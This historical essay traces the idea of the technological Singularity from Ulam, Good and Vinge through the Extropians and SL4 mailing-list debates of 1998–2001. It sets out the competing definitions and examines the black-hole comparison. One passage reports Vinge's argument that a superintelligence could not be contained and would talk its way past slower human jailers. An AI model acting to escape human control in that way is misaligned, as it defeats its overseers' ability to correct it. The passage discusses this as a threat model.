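# The technological Singularity in transhumanist debate around 2001, and the comparison with a black hole's event horizon

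## Where the idea came from and who was discussing it in 2001

The technological Singularity is a proposed turning point at which technology creates minds more intelligent than human ones. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave it that name in the early 1980s. By 2001 it was a regular topic among a small circle of people who argued about the far future on email lists and websites. Many of them explained it by comparing it to a black hole. They thought nobody living before the Singularity could see what lay beyond it, just as no light escapes from behind a black hole's boundary, the event horizon.

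Most of these people were transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Max More, a British-born philosopher, defined transhumanism in 1990 as a class of philosophies that aim at a "posthuman condition". The sociologist James Hughes quotes the full definition in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002). A posthuman is a being that has overcome those human limits, and people on the lists also spoke of a posthuman era. A superintelligence is a mind, whether a machine or a sufficiently enhanced human brain, that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

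### From von Neumann to Vinge

The oldest text that Singularity enthusiasts cite is Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician and computer pioneer who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

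Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. Ulam put quotation marks around another of von Neumann's remarks in the same paragraph but not around this one, so the word "singularity" may be Ulam's own. Ulam (1957) also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that the first draft was "written in haste". Nothing in the sentence refers to machines that think, and Vinge, who did more than anyone to make it famous, thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress.

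The British statistician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines into the discussion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far outdo any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, and he opened the paper with the claim that human survival depended on building one early.

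Vinge joined the two ideas. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. By his own account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he used it in a column of about 900 words in *Omni*, a popular science magazine. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As a writer himself, he complained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry lists this column as the earliest printed use found, and Vinge, in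 *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, called it a "first in-print fling" at the subject.

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More tells the inventor Ray Kurzweil that Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) popularised the word. Few people seem to have picked it up from a magazine column. In the novel, a few people who have sat out a stretch of history in suspended time return to an empty Earth and argue over where everyone went. Other writers took up the term over the next decade. By 1994 it was familiar enough for a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* to mock enthusiasts who thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries like microelectronics.

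### The 1993 essay

People on the lists argued as if they had all read *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk Vinge gave in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the abstract, Vinge predicted without qualification that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

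Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*, the title that the talk later carried on Kurzweil's website, named four routes to that point:

- Computers might become superhumanly intelligent in their own right.
- Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users.
- The link between person and computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to raise natural human intelligence.

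The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. Vinge based his thirty-year estimate mostly on that curve. The critic Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

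Vinge expected Good's loop to come next, and to run at high speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can test ideas in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and animals, and they would have every reason to build still faster successors. Vinge concluded that the old models of the world would stop working, and the comparison with a black hole rests on this conclusion.

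Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. He cited an August 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where participants disagreed by many orders of magnitude about the brain's raw computing power. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally assumed, in which case existing computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If that last group was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s, nothing would ever wake up, and the result would look like a golden age with no further progress.

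But he thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which banned it would only let someone else take the lead. He also didn't believe that people could keep a superintelligence locked up. He asked his readers to imagine being held by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Given a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely talk their way out. He called a mind that was like a human's but faster "weakly" superhuman. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in kind, since even a thousand years of sped-up dog thinking would probably not add up to one human insight.

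After arguing that nobody could prevent the Singularity, Vinge turned from AI to what he called intelligence amplification, in which computers and networks gradually strengthen human minds. He suspected that this would be easier than AI and suggested practical projects, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Much of the essay is about intelligence amplification, though some readers remember only its thirty-year prediction.

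### The lists and websites

The Extropians email list was the main meeting place. More and another graduate student, who wrote as Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. The list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a participant, judged the list more important than the institute's conferences and thought that many people in the mid-1990s first encountered transhumanist ideas through it. He and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to get away from what critics saw as a cultish streak in the older groups.

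Hughes estimated that thousands of people subscribed over the first decade, though far fewer can have been active at any one time. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) describes a searchable archive of about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day.

The participants included programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, whom the Observer (1995) found crammed into a Californian apartment. Hughes reports a poll of mailing-list participants from February and March 2002 in which more than 80 per cent were male, more than half were under thirty, and 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. On average they expected the next upheaval that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017, and only 21 per cent expected no such event. People who answer polls on a mailing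 list are its keenest members, so the figures describe the most active participants better than they describe the subscribers as a whole. Hughes, a critic from the left, dated Vinge's idea to the 1993 essay, which is ten years too late.

Bostrom remembered several regulars as thoughtful, including the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. Science-fiction writers read the list too. One of the Extropy Institute's founders recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that Charles Stross credited the list with the ideas in his novel *Accelerando*.

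The list's most persistent internal critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. In April 1999, aged nineteen, he opened a breakaway list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. In its charter, *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) praised the Extropians at their best as extremely intelligent, but relayed complaints that they talked too little about what to do now, had nobody with the money or position to do it, and wrote too many poor posts. He vetted every applicant to the new list, although he admitted that he would relax the standards for any millionaire with a passing interest. One member could publish an article, another could reply and the author could answer, but the exchange had to stop there. Anyone who wanted to discuss ethics, or whether a given future was desirable at all, had to go back to the Extropians.

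The SL4 mailing list came next, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top level of Yudkowsky's scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they would alarm a newcomer. He placed the Singularity at that level. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's account, describes SL4 as an offshoot of the Extropians list for people who could talk coherently about the most shocking material. Relations between the two stayed friendly. In a February 2002 notice, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky thanked the Extropy Institute for the use of its chat server and reminded readers that SL4 preferred advanced topics to another round of the basics. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation in which Yudkowsky worked with Brian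 and Sabine Atkins, began in July 2000. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Newcomers usually arrived through websites. Sandberg's Transhuman Page was one of the first. Its page *The Singularity* warned that the term had "no clear definition" and linked to eighteen texts and discussions, including a play-by-email game. John Smart, an American futurist, ran Singularity Watch. In *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) placed the event 20 to 140 years ahead, depending on the expert, and estimated that only a few tens of thousands of people had heard of the idea. Smart's introduction appeared on 27 February 2001 on both Singularity Watch and KurzweilAI.net, Kurzweil's new site, which republished Vinge's essay that same month. Kurzweil had already reached a general audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and with his site the discussion began to spread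 beyond the people who had started it.

### Arguing by email, and the debate of September 1998

Nearly all of this discussion took place by mailing list. A member would copy a few lines from someone else's message, answer them, and send the result to everyone within the hour, and others would then reply to that. The exchanges were quick, and an unknown student could contradict a well-known author in public. Bostrom writes that the quality of the posts varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print. However, a thread seldom stayed on one claim long enough to settle it. When someone objected to one route to superintelligence, others would reply that there were several more, any one of which would be enough.

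Hanson (1998), then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the idea had been the subject of thousands of conversations, but that they ranged so widely that hardly any examined it critically. He therefore organized a discussion limited to Vinge's own concept, with a set order of contributions. He invited 34 people to write comments. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join Vinge and the commentators in open discussion on the Extropians list.

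Hanson invited comments from science-fiction writers (Gregory Benford, David Brin, Damien Broderick), economists (Hal Varian, Brad De Long), the physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Good himself, and list regulars such as Finney and Yudkowsky. Bostrom, More, Brin and Broderick were among those who replied. Much of the argument was about how fast change would come and how much of it anyone could foresee.

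Even so, the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged that month show Hanson losing control of the discussion. On 11 September he complained that many people preferred to talk about their own idea of the Singularity, and said he should probably stop answering Yudkowsky. Five days later Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. He left the rest of the future open, but when asked to bet, he put a very rapid takeoff first and no Singularity at all second. Half an hour later Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He said he had assumed that Vinge had a specific theory to test, but could now find in it only the claim that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

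By its organiser's own account, the debate failed as a test of a theory. But it recorded the participants' positions better than anything else the lists produced, because for once they had written them down separately, in answer to the same text. Sandberg and Smart both referred their readers to it, and a 2013 collection reprinted eight of the commentators (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*).

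## What people on the lists meant by "the Singularity"

People on the lists already used the word loosely before Hanson's debate, and the debate did not make its meaning more precise. Two months before it, Bryan Moss (1998), in *The Singularity*, told the Extropians list that he was always hearing the term there and wasn't sure he understood it. He had come across several scenarios. In one, population growth appeared to go to infinity, so that something had to happen. In another, artificial intelligence sped up the creation of more powerful computers, and in a third, a superintelligence emerged. Moss thought the population scenario stretched statistics too far. He also doubted the computer scenario, since computers had long helped people build better computers and he saw no reason for that trend to change suddenly.

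Hanson complained during the debate that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that he didn't see the problem. Hanson had tied the discussion to Vinge's concept to avoid what he called an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky thought that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, and that they should discuss the Earth's Singularity, whatever Vinge thought of it.

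They disagreed about whether "the Singularity" named a theory or a coming event. If it names a theory, its author can say what it means and other people can test it. No one person gets to define a coming event, and people can describe it differently while talking about the same thing, provided there is only one such event. Moss's three scenarios don't obviously describe a single event.

### The thread of July 2001

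List members had the argument again on 30 July 2001, when ten people wrote in within sixteen hours. Spike Jones, an aerospace engineer in Silicon Valley, started it. He wrote that the more he learned about the Singularity, the more it puzzled him. He realised he had misunderstood the term when he saw Yudkowsky define it as the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. He also doubted that a very capable machine would automatically start to improve itself. He couldn't explain what would motivate a machine, though he understood what motivates people.

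In *What is the singularity?*, Harvey Newstrom (2001) suspected that people had decided AI was the most likely cause of the Singularity and had then started using the word to mean AI itself. He remembered the original meaning as more generic: any exponential curve soon becomes almost vertical, and nobody can predict what lies beyond that point. Self-modifying AI might produce such a curve, but so might runaway nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule), the arrival of a true religion, or strange matter destroying the universe. He asked whether anyone else remembered it this way, or whether he was having false memories.

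His memory was partly right, since Ulam's 1958 sentence was about accelerating progress in general. But the list got the word from Vinge, who wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he saw superhumanity as the essence of the Singularity. Newstrom's mathematics was also wrong, because an exponential curve keeps getting steeper but never becomes vertical.

E. Shaun Russell, the operations officer of the Extropy Institute, told Newstrom that he wasn't alone. Over the years Russell had watched both the term and the concept become "more slippery and malleable", depending on who used them. He could no longer simply say that he did not believe in the Singularity, but had to name the versions he rejected, such as "a Yudkowskian Singularity, a Smart Singularity" (John Smart's version). Russell also suggested that, since people had adapted to change about as fast as it had come, the interesting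 moment would be when the two rates diverged. This added another meaning, which depended as much on people as on machines.

### Yudkowsky's history of the word

Seventeen minutes after Russell, Yudkowsky reposted a letter of his that *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, had printed in March 2000. He wrote it to correct the columnist Michael Swaine, who had defined the Singularity as the rushing pace of change, with graphs of processing power rising steeply and forecasters failing on a massive scale. Yudkowsky answered that people now often used the word this way but that it used to mean something else, and he traced how its meaning had changed.

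In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function goes to infinity. Physicists applied the word to the centre of a black hole, where gravitational forces go to infinity and the known laws break down. Vinge borrowed it from them to describe the difficulty of understanding a future that contains beings more intelligent than the author. He kept the idea that a model fails but dropped the infinity. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* in which Vinge extrapolates technology in the ordinary way and finds himself "precipitated over an abyss".

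In Yudkowsky's account, the infinities then returned to the discussion in two ways. Some people tried to calculate a date. The best-known attempt arrived at 2035 by combining Moore's law with an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky called both parts of the calculation obsolete. Other graphs projected when engineers would control single atoms, or when life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year.

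Other people asked what would happen after the Singularity. If computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, it should double faster once computers take over. The next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, then three months. Including the first two years, the total time would stay under four years however many doublings followed, so speed would pass every limit within that time. Yudkowsky admitted that he had "half-seriously" speculated along these lines.

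Yudkowsky wrote that these two habits had then "heterodyned", as two radio signals mix to produce a third, so that "Singularity" came to mean any graph of the future that went to infinity for any reason. His example was world population, which fitted a hyperbola much better than an exponential curve and, on that hyperbola, would become infinite in 2029. Population has nothing to do with enhancing intelligence, but people easily confused this example with Vinge's idea because it was a mathematical singularity, a projection and an infinity. Yudkowsky concluded that the word, properly used, means that minds smarter than human ones will appear and that people's forecasts will fail because of them.

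The list's archive supports Yudkowsky on the confusion, because the first scenario that Moss reported in 1998 was this population curve. The curve was already wrong by then, since population growth had departed from the hyperbola in the 1970s, as Sandberg (2009) points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Yudkowsky is less reliable on the word's origin. He credited Vinge with being the first to use it about the future, but Ulam had done so in 1958, when he recalled talk of accelerating change, which is closer to what Swaine had written. Yudkowsky was right about where the transhumanists got the word, but he was wrong to treat the accelerating sense as only a later corruption.

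### The rival definitions

Sandberg joked in reply that Newstrom must come from a parallel universe where Vinge was mainly interested in amplifying human intelligence and accepted that there were other routes. In this universe, Sandberg wrote, the list was discussing Jeremy Rifkin's idea of wildly evolving AI (Rifkin is an American activist known for opposing biotechnology), while Vinge wrote dystopias about a static and predictable future. The real Vinge devoted a large part of his 1993 essay to intelligence amplification, so he is much closer to the Vinge of the parallel universe.

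By the evening people were offering their own definitions. Michael Butler wrote that "_A_ singularity is when everything seems to be happening at once", with change too fast to calculate. His stress on "A" implies there could be more than one, and "seems" makes it depend on the observer. J. R. Molloy put this next to Yudkowsky's definition, AI that exceeds the intelligence of the smartest humans, but did not compare the two. He then asked whether a friendly AI that removed the Extropians' incorrect thinking would be doing all sentient beings a favour.

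Lee Corbin liked Butler's definition but had always used two of his own. He used "Singularity", with a capital S, for a few moments of global transformation that would affect everyone's life whether they realised it or not, and "singularity", with a small s, for a weaker version in which a single entity transcends its former state in a short time. He conceded that neither matched Vinge's original usage very well, "but there may be no going back".

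Broderick replied in exasperation ("Godawmighty, you work your fingers to the bone") and pasted in a passage from *The Spike*, his book on the subject. In it, he quoted Vinge, who had told him that his own idea was "really quite limited". Vinge thought it plausible that people would create superhuman intelligences in the near historical future, and that prediction beyond that point would differ in kind from the futurism of the past. He added, "I don't necessarily see any vertical asymptotes." A vertical asymptote here would mean that progress became infinite at a definite date. Vinge was therefore rejecting the infinite growth in Newstrom's account but still held that prediction would be difficult. In the same passage, however, Broderick wrote that enthusiasts, including himself, were taking the idea much further than Vinge and expected humanity to become transhuman and then posthuman.

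An hour later Brent Allsop distinguished two drastically different meanings, more sharply than anyone else in the thread. One was the stretch of the future just over the horizon, too fast and strange for people to calculate with their present abilities. That horizon moves away as people advance, and he guessed that it would always stay about a thousand years of experience ahead of them. The other was a true infinity, something like the omega point of the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined minds processing an infinite amount of information as the universe collapses. Progress would have to become infinitely steep before some fixed date to reach that infinity, and exponential growth never does. Allsop wrote that even if people could work out the position of every atom that had ever been in the biosphere, and so bring every dead animal back to life, they would still be infinitely far from reaching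 it.

Allsop disliked the word because it made people afraid of getting lost in the Singularity. He thought that impossible, since "we cannot progress any faster than we can perceive and comprehend". His argument assumes that the people watching the progress are also the ones making it. Vinge and Yudkowsky disagreed, because they thought the minds making the progress would no longer be human and could understand what they were doing while everyone else lost track. Allsop thought it absurd that a single AI could get so far ahead without pulling everybody else up to help it.

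Zero Powers, another list member, recalled a lecture in which Vinge described the Singularity as the point beyond which nobody could predict anything, "or something like that", and posted a link to the lecture. In another message, Corbin said he couldn't tell whether Broderick agreed with Vinge's modest version. He still wanted Broderick to say how people ought to use "singularity", and whether it should mean the same as "Singularity", "the singularity" or "the Singularity".

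### Four ways of sorting the meanings

Several people tried to separate the meanings instead of choosing among them. Sandberg had done so by 1998, when Broderick repeated his scheme in a comment for the debate that Hanson organised. Sandberg distinguished three versions:

- The transcension, in which people turn into something more than human, and unknowable, by augmenting themselves or by uploading (copying their minds onto computers).
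- The inflexion point, at which progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down.
- The wall, or prediction horizon, a date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

He thought the transcension the most dangerous version to talk about, because it was so overwhelming that discussion tended to stop there.

Unlike the other definitions, the inflexion point makes the Singularity the beginning of a slowdown. Sandberg later wrote down the equation behind it. If the amount of useful knowledge to discover is limited to *K*, and people have so far discovered *X*, then knowledge might grow at the rate *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*, where *r* is a constant. Growth looks exponential while *X* is small, is fastest when *X* reaches half of *K*, and then slows towards zero. Over a long enough timescale, the whole rise would look like a brief passage from no technology to nearly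 all possible technology, with the Singularity in the middle. An old FAQ about Extropian ideas defined the word this way.

Bostrom, in his own comment for the 1998 debate, separated three claims: that technology will at some point develop extremely fast (verticality), that someone will create superintelligence, and that beyond some point people can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics (unpredictability). He thought that Vinge believed all three but could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third failed, people could say either that there had been no Singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the choice purely verbal, but wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another. Vinge replied that verticality was a plausible side effect of creating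 superintelligence. He treated superintelligence as central and kept unpredictability as part of what he had wanted the word to convey.

More offered Kurzweil three definitions in February 2002, seven months after the thread. As More and Kurzweil published them, they are:

- The wall or prediction horizon, a time beyond which nobody can say anything useful. More saw that this was really two ideas. Some people fixed the wall at a date, often around 2035. Others, like Allsop, thought of a horizon that moves forward as people do.
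- The AI-Singularity, which he also named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Superintelligent AI follows immediately on human-level AI and leaves humans behind, unless it is kind enough to upload them and raise them to its own level.
- The surge, a fast but finite passage from the human condition to a posthuman one. People could go through it in stages, and some would be further along than others. More thought it fairly likely, for instance, that very long lives would come before superintelligence.

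Yudkowsky published the last of the four schemes in September 2007 on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He divided views of the Singularity into schools of thought and gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The accelerating-change school holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technology follows curves smooth enough for people to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky placed Smart in this school with Kurzweil, whom he had accused in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002) of caring only about predicting the event. The event-horizon school holds that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at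 all without being at least as smart as those minds. Yudkowsky named Vinge as its advocate. He listed himself and Good under the intelligence explosion, the school that expects smarter minds to make still smarter ones. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

According to Yudkowsky, the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which the event-horizon school says is impossible, and assuming that progress will keep its old pace after those minds take over, which the intelligence-explosion school denies. The event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools also contradict each other, because someone who holds that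 the future after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable cannot consistently predict rapid progress to the limits of physics.

In the letter of 2000, Yudkowsky said that "Singularity" really meant superhuman intelligence and the resulting breakdown of prediction. In 2007 he still called the event horizon the word's original meaning, but he no longer counted himself an advocate of that school.

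In the table, names in the same row stand for roughly the same meaning.

| Meaning | Sandberg, by 1998 | Bostrom, 1998 | More, 2002 | Yudkowsky, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change becomes very fast | – | Verticality | Surge | Accelerating change |
| Machines outgrow human intelligence | – | Superintelligence | AI-Singularity | Intelligence explosion |
| Nobody can foresee what follows | Wall | Unpredictability | Wall | Event horizon |
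| People become posthuman | Transcension | – | Surge | – |
| Progress peaks and then slows | Inflexion point | – | – | – |

Only the failure of prediction appears in all four schemes. The schemes match less closely in the other rows. Bostrom's superintelligence only has to be built, with no explosion required, and More insisted that his surge could fall far short of the infinite rate of change that some people read into "Singularity". Yudkowsky knew of the inflexion point but refused to count it as a school. He objected that it was a definition without an argument, and asked what was supposed to follow from progress being at its fastest.

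Sandberg returned to the problem in 2009 and found nine meanings in the literature. One was a crisis brought on by growing complexity, and another was infinite progress in finite time, which he said few people if any found plausible. He reduced the main ones to accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, and credited Bostrom with seeing this grouping first. He also noted that people who shared a meaning could still picture different events. A singularity might happen to one small group or to the whole economy, and on any timescale from that of computers to that of history. Corbin had been using a capital letter to distinguish local from global singularities since at least 2001.

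### Agreeing about superintelligence, disagreeing about the Singularity

In the 1998 debate, More and Vinge both expected superintelligence, but whether they expected a Singularity depended on how they defined it. More was sure that machines would reach the human level at some point. He expected the step from there to superintelligence to be hard, taking years, decades or even centuries. He also expected the effects on the world to spread gradually, because a superintelligence would still need money and the cooperation of others. More used "Singularity" to mean a sudden transformation, so he ended his comment with "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." Vinge used it to mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence, however long that took to transform everything else.

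In 2002 Kurzweil asked More whether he saw a Singularity in the future of human civilisation. More said he did, of the surge kind. He still expected change to be rapid but continuous, and he still doubted that human-level hardware would lead immediately to superhuman minds. His forecast had hardly changed, but his answer had changed from no to yes because he now counted the surge as a kind of Singularity. A count of believers and unbelievers on the list would have misclassified him at least once, and would have missed his real disagreement with Vinge, which was about the speed of change.

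The mathematical sound of the word also caused trouble. Benford, a physicist and novelist, objected in 1998 that a simple "resistive term" in the equations makes any singularity non-singular, and that such a term is always present because nothing works perfectly. This is a valid argument against infinite growth, but Vinge could agree with it because he had never said that anything would become infinite. He questioned only whether the people left behind could hold the new minds back. Eleven years later, Sandberg was still meeting people who dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they took the name literally.

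### Other names for it

Peter McCluskey, another of Hanson's commentators, hoped it was not too late to rename the Singularity "the transcendence" or "the transcension". He thought the idea did people good by stopping them from expecting linear change. In his view they ought to expect an S-shaped curve, but the mathematical overtones of "singularity" led the more apocalyptic among them to expect something like a vertical step. Vinge agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of his term. He liked "the transcendence", and worried only that people might associate it with religious transformation. "Transcension" had a further drawback, because Sandberg was already using it for just one of his three meanings of "Singularity".

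Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon". He argued that a horizon depends on the observer, so different people would encounter it at different times and places, and nobody would ever quite reach it. The term fits Allsop's idea of a moving horizon better than "Singularity" does, but it leaves out the arrival of superintelligence, which Vinge cared about most.

Broderick's "Spike" had the best chance, since it was also the title of a book. He chose the name because technical progress plotted against time looks like a spike. KurzweilAI.net published Broderick (2001), *Excerpts from The Spike*, four days before the July thread. In the excerpts, he warns that trends become less reliable the further anyone projects them, and he rates the supposed climb towards the Singularity at 5 on a "bogosity" scale of 10, where the flat Earth scores 10. He also quotes Daniel Clemmensen, who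 concedes that the event is "not actually a mathematical singularity" but expects progress to become so fast that there is no effective difference.

"The Spike" avoids the word "singularity" but is named after the shape of a graph, the same picture that had caused the trouble. Vinge had told Broderick that he saw no need for the graph to go vertical. A spike on a graph normally comes back down, but Broderick wrote that nobody would ever reach the top of this one. Everyone in the July thread kept writing "singularity".

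None of the replacements took over. Sandberg reported in 2009 that some critics wanted to drop the term "singularity" altogether. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, people have used the term inconsistently and the AI alignment community no longer uses it much.

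## What the comparison with a black hole says, and where it fails

People who compared the Singularity to a black hole had different parts of the black hole in mind. Some meant the event horizon, which hides the region inside it from outside observers. Others meant the gravitational singularity at the centre, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, breaks down. Often they didn't say which. The difference matters because being unable to see the future is a different problem from having theories that no longer apply to it.

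### The physics

A rocket that leaves the Earth's surface at a little over 11 kilometres a second can switch off its engine and never fall back. More generally, the speed needed to escape from a mass *M*, starting at a distance *r* from its centre, is √(2*GM*/*r*), where *G* is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. If the same mass occupies a smaller ball, the escape speed at its surface is higher. It equals the speed of light, *c*, when the ball's radius is

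*r* = 2*GM*/*c*²

This derivation uses Newton's physics, but general relativity gives the same formula for the Schwarzschild radius, the radius of a black hole that has no spin or electric charge. The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, *G* is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in metric units and *c* is 3 × 10⁸ metres a second, so the Sun's Schwarzschild radius is about 3 kilometres. Its actual radius is about 700,000 kilometres. To become a black hole, the Earth would have to shrink to the size of a pea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009).

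In Newton's physics, a powerful enough rocket could climb out of such an object. In general relativity nothing can, because nothing travels faster than light. No force can stop the matter inside from collapsing further, either. The event horizon is the boundary of the region that nothing can escape.

A black hole need not be dense when it forms. An object's Schwarzschild radius grows in proportion to its mass, and the volume inside grows with the cube of that radius, so a heavier object can become a black hole at a lower density. A ball of water at its ordinary density, with a couple of hundred million times the Sun's mass, would lie inside its own Schwarzschild radius.

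Suppose someone falls towards a black hole, flashing a lamp at every tick of her watch, while a friend looks on from a safe distance. The friend receives the flashes at longer and longer intervals, and their light grows redder and fainter. Only flashes sent before she crosses the horizon can get out, so to the friend she seems to hang for ever just above it. By her own watch she crosses within a finite time, and Encyclopedia Britannica's *Event Horizon* says she finds nothing abnormal around her as she does.

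This is true only if she chooses a large black hole. A person in free fall doesn't feel gravity itself, because her whole body falls together, but she does feel the difference between the pull on her feet and the pull on her head. For a person of height *h*, this difference is about 2*GMh*/*r*³. Since *r* at the horizon is proportional to *M*, the difference there is proportional to 1/*M*². For someone two metres tall at the horizon of a black hole as heavy as the Sun, it is about two billion times the Earth's gravity, and it would tear her apart well before she got there. If the black hole is a hundred million times heavier, the difference at the horizon is less than a millionth of the Earth's gravity, and she won't notice it.

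Once she is inside, every path open to her leads to the centre, because the centre lies in her future. In a black hole of that size, she reaches it in less than half an hour.

An observer falling into a black hole could not detect the event horizon with any instrument she carried. The horizon's location depends on everything that will ever happen around it, including what falls in later, so local measurements cannot find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls event horizons "prescient" for this reason. Physicists have proposed other kinds of boundary that a team of observers could in principle find, but these are not event horizons in the standard sense.

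People outside a black hole that has settled down can learn only its mass, spin and electric charge. If two stars collapse into black holes with the same three values, the black holes are identical, whatever the stars were made of. So outsiders can predict a black hole's effect on its surroundings very well without knowing anything about what fell in.

The gravitational singularity is harder to define. On the most widely accepted definition, spacetime has a singularity if some path through it stops, so that a traveller who followed it would "run out of world" after a finite time. A singularity isn't strictly a place, because the structure that gives places their location has broken down. Many physicists think that general relativity (GR) fails at this point, and that nature does something the theory cannot describe. The physicist Sean Carroll wrote in a comment under Scott Aaronson's blog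 post *The event horizon’s involved, but the singularity is committed* that the theorems predicting singularities are better thought of as "GR-breaking-down theorems".

### What Vinge borrowed

Vinge's 1983 column shows that he had the centre of the black hole in mind. In a passage from *The Spike* that Broderick posted in July 2001, Broderick reports Vinge's reasons for choosing the word "singularity". Vinge told him that he had meant "a place where a model of physical reality fails", and that he was also attracted by another feature of many singularities in general relativity, "the unknowability of things close to or in the singularity".

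The failure of a model and the presence of a horizon are separate reasons for not knowing what happens somewhere. A failed model needs a better one to replace it, and physicists hope that a quantum theory of gravity will one day describe what happens at the centre of a black hole. A horizon stops signals from getting out, but the model may still work inside it. General relativity still works just inside a black hole's horizon, so physicists can calculate what the falling woman will meet there, although she can never report back. They cannot calculate what happens at the gravitational singularity, and sending someone to look would not help, because no signal could get out.

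Vinge's comparison needed a claim that physics doesn't supply. In *The Singularity* (1999), Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, quotes a passage from Vinge's fiction in which characters define the Singularity as a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must take over. They then add that the new models are "beyond our intelligence". Physicists looking for a theory of quantum gravity expect to understand it if they find it. Whether people could ever understand a world run by superintelligences depends on what minds can grasp, and the behaviour of collapsing stars is no evidence about that.

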